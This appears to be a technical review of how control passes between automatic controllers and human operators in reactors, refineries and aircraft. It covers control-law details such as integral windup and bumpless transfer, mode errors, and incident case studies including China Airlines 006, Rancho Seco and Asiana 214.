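# Transfer of control between automated systems and human operators in safety-critical plants: failure modes and how they are modelled

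## Who controls the plant, and what a takeover involves

A takeover is the transfer of control over a physical process from an automatic controller to a person. Control engineers call the process the plant, whether it is a nuclear reactor, a refinery unit or an aircraft in flight. Automatic controllers do most of the routine work in all of these, and people supervise them. When a controller fails, reaches its design limits or is switched off, a person has to take control of a process that is already running, often with little warning. The takeover begins at the first sign that a person is needed and ends when that person has the plant under stable control.

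### The loop, the trip and the operator

Automatic control relies on a feedback loop. *Process Controls*, a US Department of Energy training handbook for nuclear facilities, gives the example of a storage tank whose water level must stay constant. A transmitter measures the level. The controller compares the measurement with the level an operator has chosen, computes how far to open the supply valve to remove the difference, and moves the valve. The new flow changes the level, and the cycle repeats. As long as the process stays in its normal range, the operator sets the target and is otherwise outside the loop. The operator must still be able to run the process by hand if the control system fails.

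A large plant has many such loops, and the operator's job becomes supervising them. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, call this supervisory control, in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop. The name comes from the operator's likeness to a manager who gives general directions and leaves the details to staff. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Their simplest example of intervention is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to keep the doors open.

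The controller on the tank is a regulating controller, which keeps a variable near its target during normal operation. Reactors also have protection systems, which shut the reactor down (a "trip" or "scram") or start emergency equipment when a variable passes a safe limit. According to the IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), operators can typically switch a regulating controller to manual when they want to, but have little scope to intervene in a protection system, which is almost always fully automatic. Some plants add backup controls that act earlier, to keep variables from reaching the trip limits.

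In a nuclear plant, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, electronics trigger the safeguards in extreme conditions, while operators carry out the follow-up and manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a reactor trip, which shuts the reactor down automatically, so a person or an automated system has to stabilize it.

How much of this a designer can leave to a person depends partly on how quickly a failure develops. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She considered manual shutdown usable if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and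 the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

### Why plants keep a person

Plants keep human operators mainly because designers cannot foresee everything. The IAEA's experts expected the operator to remain for the foreseeable future because analysts can only partly predict how plants and people will behave. In a situation outside the design assumptions, a person can recognize patterns in noisy data, make decisions with incomplete information and sometimes catch a mistake in time to correct it. Bainbridge also noted that automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

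The IAEA experts warned that people generally make poor backups for automated systems, since tasks are usually automated because they exceed what a person can do. The task is still just as hard when the machine fails. There is therefore a good case for keeping an operator in the control room to handle unexpected events, but a much weaker one for relying on the operator to replace a controller that was faster and more precise.

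The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unveiled its final Part 53 rule for new reactors on 25 March 2026 (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule includes a class of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on any human action to mitigate an accident. In *Human-System Interaction in NRC's Risk-Informed Framework for Advanced Reactors*, which discusses the draft rule, Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino (2025) expected people at such plants still to serve as backup, deal with misaligned systems and form part of defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). They also pointed out that people there could still do harm through inappropriate actions.

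### How much the machine does

The degree of automation is the share of sensing, analysis, decision and action that the machine performs. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) sets out five levels for nuclear plants. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) gives a scale with the same five levels as the NRC's current reference.

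| Level | The automation | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Does nothing | Performs every task |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some parts of a task | Performs the other parts |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when the operator directs it to | Monitors closely, approves actions, may intervene |
| 4. Operation by exception | Performs all tasks unless specified situations arise | Approves critical decisions in those situations, may intervene |
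| 5. Autonomous operation | Performs all tasks | Monitors, and acts as backup if necessary, feasible and permitted |

Consent and exception differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, for example because of a distraction. Under consent, the system waits for approval. Under exception, in the version that Choi and Kim apply to computerized procedures, the system announces its next action and goes ahead unless the operator rejects it within a set time.

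A single number also leaves out much about how a plant is automated. Choi and Kim criticize Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-point scale because it cannot describe a system that automates most of the analysis and leaves all of the action to people. One plant can also operate at different levels at different times. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerized procedure that normally runs by consent, but that operators switch down to shared operation when they want to control each step themselves. The levels help describe who does what, though Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that they predict how well people perform.

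### Passing control back and forth

The clearest classification of transfers comes from research on automated cars. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* distinguishes six types by whether the transfer is required, who initiates it, and who is in control afterwards. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* adds a distinction between scheduled, emergency and non-emergency handovers.

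These distinctions also apply to plants. A process that is started manually and then runs automatically has a planned transfer at every start-up. An operator who takes manual control of the tank's valve to keep in practice makes an optional transfer. When a controller loses its level signal and drops out, the transfer is forced.

Control can also change hands against the wishes of whoever has it. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible transfers in reactors where a person and an artificial intelligence system share control. The machine can ask the person to take over, and the person can ask for control back or override the machine. The person can also pass control to the machine, or the machine can override the person, for instance when the operator appears incapacitated. Returning to automatic control carries risks too,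 since an operator may hand the plant back while the condition that made the takeover necessary persists.

### From fault to stable control

Suppose the level transmitter on the tank breaks. A successful takeover then runs like this:

1. **Fault.** The transmitter sticks at a reading slightly below the target. The controller holds the supply valve too far open, and the tank slowly fills.
2. **Cue.** The water reaches a separate high-level switch, and an alarm sounds.
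3. **Noticing.** The operator registers the alarm among everything else going on.
4. **Diagnosis.** The operator checks a second gauge and concludes that the transmitter is wrong and the valve is fine.
5. **Decision.** The operator chooses to control the valve by hand and keep the process running.
6. **Action.** The operator switches the controller to manual and partly closes the valve.
7. **Stable control.** The level on the second gauge comes back to normal, and small adjustments hold it there.

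The fault comes before the takeover, sometimes long before, and a controller that works perfectly can lengthen the delay between them. If the tank springs a slow leak, the controller opens the valve to make up the loss, so the level looks normal. Bainbridge called this camouflage. Operators may not see the trend until it is beyond control.

Noticing, diagnosis, decision and action match the functions that O'Hara and colleagues call monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. Crews do not always go through them in order. They may act first and diagnose afterwards, as with the heavily practised responses that Bainbridge recommended to "buy time". They may also have to return to diagnosis when the first action does not work. All of this has to happen while action can still help.

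A takeover can go wrong in five ways: it can be missed, late, unneeded, wrong or incomplete. Mascherona and colleagues describe the last four as forms of inadequate takeover ("prolonged, spontaneous, incorrect, incomplete"), and their analysis also covers missed takeovers.

An operator who silences the alarm and lets the tank overflow has missed the takeover. A late takeover comes after the point where it would have prevented the damage, sometimes because the machine requested help too late. In a wrong takeover, the operator takes control but does the wrong thing, such as opening the valve further. An incomplete takeover leaves part of the job undone. Mascherona and colleagues cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power station, in which the transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control was not completed. Reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, and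 coolant pressure also rose.

An unneeded takeover differs from the other types because the automation was working. If the second gauge on the tank had been faulty, the same careful operator would have switched a working control loop to manual and perhaps run the tank dry. Analysts call a harmful wrong action an error of commission, as distinct from failing to take a needed action. Both wrong and unneeded takeovers can be errors of commission.

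### The hardest tasks and the least practice

Bainbridge's paper is the classic account of why trained people may handle a takeover badly. She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and little thought is given to supporting the operator in doing them.

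A takeover may require the operator to control the plant by hand. An experienced process operator can bring the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and then makes corrections that set the output swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, particularly the feel for how far to move a control and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice after taking over. Takeovers also usually happen when something is wrong with the process, and therefore require more skill than average from an operator whose skill has declined. Clumsy control makes the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot easily tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from the last correction.

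Operators' knowledge weakens in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly on an alarm has no time for this and must decide on minimal information.

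Watching the automation does not keep the operator prepared. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms must therefore monitor the plant, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarms failed. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer works faster and takes more variables into account than the person can.

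Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms at least get practice.

The paper is a five-page argument and contains no experiment on takeovers. Several of its premises had research behind them in 1983, but its conclusion that automation makes the remaining human work harder was an inference, and how much harder it becomes in a given plant has to be measured. She also acknowledged that her remedies were partial. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies.

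One of her recommendations is in tension with later advice. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that gets worse gradually is hard to catch. The IAEA experts wanted systems to fail gradually, so that operators would not suddenly have to take control of something they had little practice with. Both dangers are real, and O'Hara and colleagues ask for automation that degrades safely when it becomes unreliable, with a warning early enough for the operator to get involved before the controller fails.

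## What state the controller leaves behind

A person who takes over from a controller starts with its last command, or with whatever replaces that command when the controller disengages. The switch to manual control can move a valve before the person does anything. Even if nothing moves, the plant can be badly out of balance when the person takes over. Both problems result from how a controller calculates its output.

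### The control law

Most industrial controllers use proportional-integral control or a variant of it. For the supply valve on a storage tank, the calculation is

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_c\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau\right]$$

- $u(t)$ is the controller's output at time $t$, here the valve opening in percent.
- $u_0$ is the bias, the output at the start if there is no error.
- $e(t)$ is the error: the target level minus the measured level, in percent of the instrument's range.
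- $K_c$ is the gain. With a gain of 2, an error of 1% opens the valve by 2 percentage points.
- $T_i$ is the integral time. If the error stays constant, the integral term takes this long to grow as large as the proportional term.

The proportional term, $K_c e(t)$, depends only on the present error and is zero when the error is zero. The integral term adds up past error and stops changing only when the error is zero. The controller needs it because the right valve opening depends on how much water is leaving the tank. If demand rises, the valve has to stay further open even after the level has returned to target, and only the integral term can hold it there. Once the level has settled, the bias and the integral term add up to the opening that the plant needs at its present load, which an operator who takes over also needs to know.

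Suppose the level is on target and the automatic output is 62%. The manual station has its own setting, still at 40% from its last use. If the operator switches to manual, the valve closes by 22 points, the supply falls by roughly a third, and the level starts to drop. An operator who switched because a reading looked suspicious now has to deal with a real disturbance as well as a suspected fault.

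The return to automatic can go wrong as well. In a basic controller, the calculation continues while the operator works the valve by hand. Say the gain is 2, the integral time is 5 minutes, and the operator keeps the level 5% below target for 10 minutes. The integral term grows by

$$\frac{2}{5} \times 5 \times 10 = 20 \text{ points}$$

None of this affects the valve yet. The operator then brings the level back to target, sets the valve to 62% and returns to automatic. If the controller's output was 62% when the operator took over, it is now 82%, so the valve jumps open by 20 points although the error is zero. The tank then overfills, because the integral term shrinks only while the level is above target. Removing the 20 points takes as much accumulated error as adding them did, for example 5% above target for 10 minutes.

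Engineers call this integral windup. It also happens in automatic operation when a valve reaches its limit. If the valve is fully open and the level is still low, the integral term keeps growing. When the level recovers, the valve stays open until the excess in the integral term is gone.

### Making the switch smooth

The standard remedy for a jump at the switch is output tracking, in which whichever side is not in control copies the side that is:

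1. In automatic, the manual station copies the controller's output. It reads 62% when the operator switches, so the valve does not move.
2. In manual, the controller takes the operator's setting as its output and works backwards. If the operator holds the valve at 60% with the level 5% low, the proportional term is 10 points, so the controller sets the bias and integral term to a total of 50.
3. On the return to automatic, the terms add up to 60% and the valve stays where it is. From there the integral term rises by 2 points a minute for as long as the 5% error lasts.

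Some systems also make the target copy the measured level during manual control. The error is then zero when automatic control resumes, so nothing moves, but the tank stays at its current level until someone restores the proper target.

Anti-windup limits how far the integral term builds up while the valve is at its limit. The simplest version stops integrating whenever the output has reached a limit and the error would push it further. Another continually compares the computed output with what the valve can deliver and uses the difference to shrink the integral term. If the computed output is 115% and the valve stops at 100%, the controller removes the 15-point excess over a set time. With either version, the valve can start closing soon after the level recovers.

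A switch between automatic and manual that causes no jump in the command is a bumpless transfer. Tracking usually achieves it, and anti-windup keeps the stored integral term reasonable, but all of these techniques leave gaps:

- **Output tracking** copies a signal, which may differ from what the equipment is doing. If the valve has stuck, or someone has closed a hand valve in the same pipe, the copied number is wrong. Tracking also needs power.
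- **Anti-windup** depends on the right limit. If a valve jams at 70% and the controller's limit is still 100%, the integral term can wind up as before. While the valve is at its limit, nothing is controlling the level, and anti-windup gives the operator no warning of that.
- **Bumpless transfer** preserves a wrong command as faithfully as a right one. It also cannot ensure that the operator completes the transfer, which is what went wrong at Arkansas Nuclear One.

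A refinery incident from 1975 shows why preserving the controller's command may not be enough. Lieberman, in *Averting dangers of automated controls*, recalls noticing a local gauge that read 450 pounds per square inch on a distillation column designed for 360. A corrosion inhibitor had plugged the relief valve, which should have opened at 320, and the pressure tap that fed both the pressure controller and the high-pressure alarm, so none of them responded. The controller adjusted the steam that heated the column, so Lieberman switched the steam to manual and used the local gauge as a guide. A bumpless switch alone would have kept the steam flowing at the rate that had produced the dangerous pressure.

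### Masked compensation

The refinery controller was working from a false reading. A controller with accurate readings can also hide a fault, through the camouflage Bainbridge described. A worked example shows how long the fault can stay hidden.

Suppose the leak in the tank keeps growing, so that the valve has to open by another half point every minute. With the same gain and integral time as before, the level settles only 1.25% below target, because an error of that size raises the integral term by half a point a minute. Starting from 62%, the valve takes about 76 minutes to open fully. The level looks almost normal until then, but afterwards it falls because the valve cannot open any further. An operator who takes over at this point and returns the valve to its usual 62% immediately leaves it 38 points below the opening needed.

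The leak shows up in the valve opening. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movement of variables. For the tank, this could mean an alarm on the control margin, the distance between the controller's output and its limit. An alarm set at 85% open would sound after 46 minutes and leave half an hour to find the leak. It would also sound whenever demand for water was high, and operators learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Comparing the valve opening with the measured outflow would work better, since a leak increases the opening but not the measured outflow.

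### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. The autopilot was on, and a performance management system was holding the altitude and setting the thrust. The autopilot could control roll only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could not move the rudder, which a pilot would normally use when an engine on one side loses thrust.

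*China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the flight from its data recorder. At about 10:10 Pacific time the airspeed rose in turbulence and the system pulled back the throttles. When it advanced them again a minute later, engine No. 4, the outermost on the right wing, failed to accelerate with the others. The aircraft now had more thrust on the left, so it tended to yaw and roll right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel left. At about 10:12:42 the engine flamed out, and the wheel had to turn much further.

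| Time | Wheel deflection to the left | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 31% | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 100% | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | 100% | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 96% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 87% | 64° right |

At 10:13:58 the wings were exactly level, and the autopilot had been at its limit for 15 seconds.

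The compensation also added drag to an aircraft that was already losing speed, because holding the wings level without rudder made it fly slightly sideways. At its weight, its long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, but the performance management system kept it at 41,000. As the speed fell, the ailerons became less effective, so the wheel had to turn further to keep the wings level.

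The captain was concentrating on the airspeed. He switched off the performance management system to start a descent, and when the speed kept falling, he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the left command that had been opposing the roll. The recorder then shows the wheel as much as 59° to the right, in the direction the aircraft was already rolling.

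The aircraft rolled through a full circle, with its nose at one point almost 70° below the horizon, and lost about 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, both pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed. The NTSB found no support for this and concluded that the pilots were spatially disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the horizon came into view. Parts of the tail had broken off, and two people were seriously injured.

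A bumpless transfer would have kept the wheel at about 22°, which was already too little. But that limit applied only to the autopilot, and the captain could turn the wheel more than twice as far. He also had full rudder available but used none of it before losing control. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then to disengage the autopilot. It also advised them to hold the controls firmly when they did so. This procedure goes further than a bumpless transfer because it removes the imbalance before the pilot takes over.

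A display of control margin would have shown the autopilot going from 31% to 87% of its limit in about 40 seconds, while the bank angle hardly changed. An alarm at 75% would have sounded at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. It is uncertain whether he would have responded. The turned wheel was in front of him the whole time, though the NTSB noted that it was not part of his regular instrument scan. He might have noticed an alarm even though he did not notice the wheel.

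The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It noted in support that the crew had more than three minutes to react and that the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights without an accident. The takeover was clearly within a trained crew's ability. But the NTSB also found that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that only the airspeed and the control wheel showed the situation getting worse. For most of the time the crew had to react, the attitude indicator would have shown the captain level or nearly level wings.

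### Rancho Seco

Ten months later, the integrated control system (ICS) at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant near Sacramento lost power and stopped working all at once. The ICS coordinated the reactor, feedwater, turbine and steam valves to match electricity demand. According to the NRC's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco*, its signals to the valves ran from −10 volts for fully closed to +10 volts for fully open. Without power the signal was zero, which corresponded to half open. The designers had chosen this because they believed half-open valves would disturb the plant less than fully open or fully closed ones.

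At 4:13:47 on 26 December 1985, with the plant at 76% power, the ICS lost its internal power supply. The steam and feedwater valves it controlled went to half open, and the main feedwater pumps slowed until they delivered no water. Without feedwater to remove heat, the reactor coolant's temperature and pressure rose. The reactor tripped 16 seconds after the power loss.

After the trip, the reactor was producing little heat, but steam was still escaping through half-open valves, and auxiliary pumps were feeding cold water to the steam generators through other half-open valves. The coolant temperature fell by 180°F (100°C) in 26 minutes. The designers had chosen these failure positions as a compromise, but they provided too little cooling before the trip and far too much after it.

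The operators could not correct the valves from their usual manual stations, which ran on the same ICS power. Within about two minutes they realized the stations had no power, and they sent colleagues to close eight valves by handwheel at four places around the plant. Panels outside the control room could have closed six of the eight without ICS power, but the crew overlooked these panels. Workers isolated those six valves within about nine minutes.

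The two auxiliary feedwater valves took longer. An operator closed one of them completely, thought it was still partly open and forced it with a wrench. This broke the handwheel mechanism, and a spring reopened the valve. The isolation valve behind it had seized because the plant had never maintained it. Water filled one steam generator and spilled into the steam line.

Meanwhile, several people inspected the ICS power supplies without noticing that two clearly marked switches were off. A second shift supervisor found them at 4:40 and turned them back on. The manual stations regained power but had lost their settings. Each had a memory module that stored the operator's command, and after a power loss the module could restart at 0% or 100%, depending on its internal wiring. The operators reported that the valves received a signal to open fully. By then colleagues had closed or isolated all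 but the damaged valve, which the operators immediately shut from the control room.

This was the same kind of bump as the 22-point jump on the tank, but much larger. In later tests the signal to one auxiliary feedwater valve returned at 100% and the signal to its twin at 0%. The signals for main feedwater pump speed started at 100% and drifted to zero in under a minute. The investigators could not fully explain why the tests differed from what the operators had reported.

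An alarm on control margin, which would have helped on the 747, would have given no warning at Rancho Seco, because the ICS controlled the valves normally until it lost control of them completely. The autopilot of Air France 447 similarly disconnected without a gradual decline in 2009. The margin that shrank at Rancho Seco was electrical. A monitor cut off all ICS power if either of two 24-volt supplies dropped to 22 volts, because the designers thought a complete loss of power was better understood than operation at low voltage. The investigators concluded that the monitor had probably tripped falsely because of a bad connection and a design that was sensitive to it.

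Tests found that the voltage reaching the monitor was 1 volt lower than the supply voltage. A gauge on the supply would have shown a normal reading, while one at the monitor's input would have shown that about half of the two-volt margin was gone. The connection's resistance was changing over time, so it is unclear how much warning a gauge at the input would have given before the failure.

The alarm that sounded when the power was lost, "ICS or Fan Power Failure", also covered a loss of cabinet ventilation and the failure of one redundant power supply, neither of which required immediate action. A separate alarm for a total loss of power, with a list of the positions each valve would take, would have shown the operators the state in which the ICS had left the plant. The main feedwater recorder was also misleading. It depended on ICS power and failed to the middle of its scale, showing about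 3 million pounds an hour when the flow was zero.

The reactor vessel was not close to failing. The NRC estimated that the coolant would have had to cool rapidly by another 215°F (about 120°C), at high pressure, to threaten it seriously. But the crew was somewhat lucky to have twelve operators on shift when the rules required only seven. Seven operators would have had to do many of the jobs one after another.

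The plant had lost ICS power before, in January 1979, and still had no emergency procedure for it. Operators had no training on how the plant would respond to the loss of power or to its return. The NRC concluded that without changes to the plant, the incident "should have been expected". Five weeks after the incident, the NRC's *Transient Due to Loss of Power to Integrated Control System* (1986) described it to every US nuclear plant with an operating licence or construction permit. The notice asked them to consider the lessons but did not require them to act.

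## Confusion about which mode is active

The Rancho Seco operators soon realized that their manual stations did not work. In other cases, operators can act on a false belief about who or what is in control and discover the mistake only when the plant does something unexpected. Control systems have modes, settings that determine what the system controls and how it responds to commands. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is actually active.

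For *When Soft Controls Get Slippery*, Stubler and O'Hara (1998) reviewed incidents involving on-screen controls and visited thirteen nuclear, fossil-fuel and chemical plants. They explain that designers create modes by giving one piece of equipment more than one function. They class mode errors as slips, in which a person intends one thing and does another. Skilled operators are more prone to slips than beginners because they pay less attention to well-practised actions.

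An operator who is paying attention can still make a mode error by misunderstanding how the machine changes mode. A clearer display may prevent a slip, but it does little to help an operator who does not know what the displayed mode does.

### How operators lose track of the mode

The same control can have different effects in different modes. Suppose the controller on the storage tank has two arrow keys, which change the target level in automatic and the valve opening in manual. An operator who believes the controller is in manual taps the down key ten times to close the valve by 10 points. If the controller is in automatic, the taps lower the target by 10%, and the controller, with a gain of 2, immediately closes the valve by 20 points. The valve moves in the expected direction, so the operator may take this as confirmation that manual control is working.

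A mode can also change without anyone selecting it, which is called an indirect mode change. The tank's controller might switch to manual when it loses its level signal, or change mode as a side effect of a command to another part of the system. An operator who tracks the mode by remembering the last button pressed will miss these changes.

Some transfers take effect only after a second step, or once the equipment meets a condition. An operator who has done the first step may think the transfer is already complete. The display can reinforce this belief by showing the selected mode instead of the active one. For example, a "manual" lamp wired to the button lights when the operator presses it, even if the controller has not released the valve.

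Alarms can leave out the mode as well. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describes a case at an Arizona utility in which a generator's voltage regulator was in manual mode, so a connected stabilizer was not operating. The alarm alerted a technician that the stabilizer had tripped, but the message did not give the regulator's mode. The utility did not report the mode change to the transmission operator within the required 30 minutes.

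### Arkansas Nuclear One

On the evening of 25 April 2010, Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One was running at about 19.5% power after a refuelling outage. Its neutron detectors showed about 30% because staff had set them to read high for low-power tests. Technicians were about to adjust them down to the true figure, calculated from the plant's heat balance.

Like Rancho Seco, the plant had an ICS. It used the detectors' signal to position the control rods, so an adjustment could make the rods move. To prevent this, the procedure required operators to first put the Reactor Demand station and the Diamond station, which controlled the rods, in manual.

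Entergy's *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation that Resulted in a Reactor Trip* (2010) describes an exchange in which the lead technician told a control room operator, "we are ready to place the ICS to manual," and the operator answered, "ICS is in manual." This was true of the Reactor Demand station, but the rod station was still in automatic, as it normally would be at that stage. The technician signed off the step for both stations.

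The technicians calibrated the first of four channels and, at about 21:25, bypassed the second and turned its test switch. The ICS then registered a large negative error in neutron power, as if the reactor were producing too little, and withdrew control rods for 38 seconds. Indicated power rose from 30% to 49.55%. One protection channel tripped on high neutron flux and another on high coolant pressure, which was enough to shut the reactor down.

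True power was probably lower, because the detectors had been reading about one and a half times the heat-balance figure. If that ratio held, the reactor peaked at around 32%. Entergy judged the added risk insignificant, and the protection system worked as designed. But the operators did not stop the rods. According to a draft of what became NRC Information Notice 2011-02, circulated by Beaulieu (2010) in *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, events moved too fast for the operators to finish diagnosing the withdrawal and respond.

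Mascherona and colleagues call this an incomplete transfer, but in Entergy's account one station was already in manual and nobody switched the other. The technician and the operator both used the name "ICS" for a system with two separate mode settings, so each could think their exchange had established which mode the system was in.

Entergy attributed the trip mainly to poor use of procedures. The technician should have read the step aloud word for word, and the operator should have checked the stations and had a colleague confirm. Entergy's corrective actions covered supervision, communication and training, and the event report lists no change to the stations or their displays. Reading the step aloud would probably have prevented the trip, since the step named the rod station. But this safeguard relied on people following the rule every time in a job they normally did twice a week.

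### The 2019 voltage regulator event

On 9 March 2019, Unit 3 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was at full power when the grid's balancing authority asked for a change in reactive power because the transmission system's voltage was too high. Reactive power is the part of a generator's output that affects voltage but delivers no net energy. Operators adjust it by changing the generator's excitation, the current that produces its magnetic field. In automatic mode, a limiter keeps the excitation from going too low.

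According to the Tennessee Valley Authority's *Automatic Reactor Scram Due to Turbine Load Reject* (2019), an operator used the wrong hand switch and put the voltage regulator in manual, which removed the limiter. The operator moved the switch briefly several times and, when the indications did not change, held it for two to three seconds. Excitation fell too far, protective equipment disconnected the generator, and the reactor tripped. The unit also lost all off-site power, and its four emergency diesel generators started as designed.

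No component had failed, and the operator was under no time pressure. In Stubler and O'Hara's terms, the event began when the operator selected the wrong control. Changing the mode then made the adjustment dangerous, because the limiter that would have restrained it in automatic mode was no longer active. The Tennessee Valley Authority left the root cause to a later supplement, and its first report does not establish which mode the operator believed was active.

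The plant put plastic covers over the mode switches on all three units and told operators to check the regulator's mode before adjusting reactive power. The covers make an accidental mode change less likely, and the check gives operators a chance to notice one if it happens.

NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals* lists this event alongside one from May 2019, in which operators trying to raise the pressure in a reactor's pressurizer mistakenly changed the controller's input error. The NRC counted four plant trips in 18 months from lapses in operator fundamentals. That category is much broader than mode errors, so the rate of mode errors cannot be calculated from this count.

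Stubler and O'Hara recommended three ways to prevent mode errors: remove modes, make them easier to tell apart, or arrange the controls so that an input that is harmless in one mode is also harmless in another. They found that plants often had expensive systems to limit the consequences of errors but lacked cheap features to prevent them. They also found little guidance on how well the remedies work or whether combining them helps.

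### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 had serious injuries. The pilot flying was an experienced captain training on the 777, and an instructor was monitoring. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service.

The 777's autopilot controls the flight path, and its autothrottle controls engine thrust. In speed mode, the autothrottle adjusts thrust to keep the airspeed the pilots have selected. In hold mode, it leaves the thrust levers wherever the pilot puts them and does not control airspeed. NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains that Boeing created hold mode so that pilots could adjust thrust temporarily without having to disengage the autothrottle, which older models required.

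The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), he selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which flies to the altitude the pilots have set. They had set 3,000 feet and the aircraft was at about 1,500, so the automation added thrust and began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle in hold.

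The times below come from the flight recorders, in the NTSB text that Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces.

| Time | Event | Autothrottle mode | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:25.7 | Pilot selects flight level change | Thrust | About 170 |
| 11:26:28.8 | Pilot disconnects the autopilot | Thrust | 169 |
| 11:26:33 | Thrust levers reach idle | Hold | About 165 |
| 11:27:14.8 | Aircraft descends through 500 feet | Hold | 137 |
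| 11:27:23.3 | Speed drops below the landing reference speed | Hold | 132 |
| 11:27:39.3 | Caution alert sounds at 124 feet | Hold | 114 |
| 11:27:43 | Instructor pushes the thrust levers forward | Hold | About 110 |
| 11:27:44.7 | Autothrottle leaves hold | Thrust | Not given |

The pilots had selected 137 knots soon after the autothrottle went into hold. For the first 42 seconds in hold, the aircraft was flying faster than its selected speed. An autothrottle in speed mode would probably also have kept thrust low then, so the falling airspeed was not a sign that anything was wrong. The mode displays in front of both pilots showed hold, but neither they nor a third pilot observing from behind noticed the change. The idle engines became evidence of the wrong mode only after the speed fell below 137 knots. The instructor advanced the thrust levers about 28 seconds later, when the aircraft was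 too low and slow to climb away.

Earlier in this approach, the crew had already seen the autothrottle change mode in response to an autopilot mode change. At 11:21:49 the autothrottle was in hold while the aircraft descended in flight level change. Two minutes later the crew switched the autopilot to a mode that keeps a chosen rate of descent, and the autothrottle automatically went to speed mode. A pilot could easily get the impression that the autothrottle always controls the speed.

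The autothrottle came close to controlling airspeed again. The aircraft had two flight directors, which show pilots how to steer, each with its own switch. These switches had no obvious connection to thrust, but according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the autothrottle returns to speed mode if the autopilot and both flight directors are off. The pilot flying turned his flight director off at 11:26:43, but the instructor's stayed on. If both had been off at the same time, even briefly, the autothrottle would have maintained 137 knots.

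The NTSB found that the pilot flying had a "faulty mental model" of the automation, and it listed his unintended deactivation of airspeed control as part of the probable cause. It also found that the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training contributed to the accident by making a mode error more likely. It recommended a simpler design and better training.

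Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. At 500 feet, either the idle thrust or the steep descent was reason enough for the crew to abandon the landing, whatever the autothrottle was doing. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The NTSB also cited poor monitoring, fatigue and weak supervision. Albright, a pilot, thinks its report gave too little weight to the crew's reluctance to challenge a senior colleague and to the difficulty of flying a large aircraft by eye.

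### Modelling the machine and the operator

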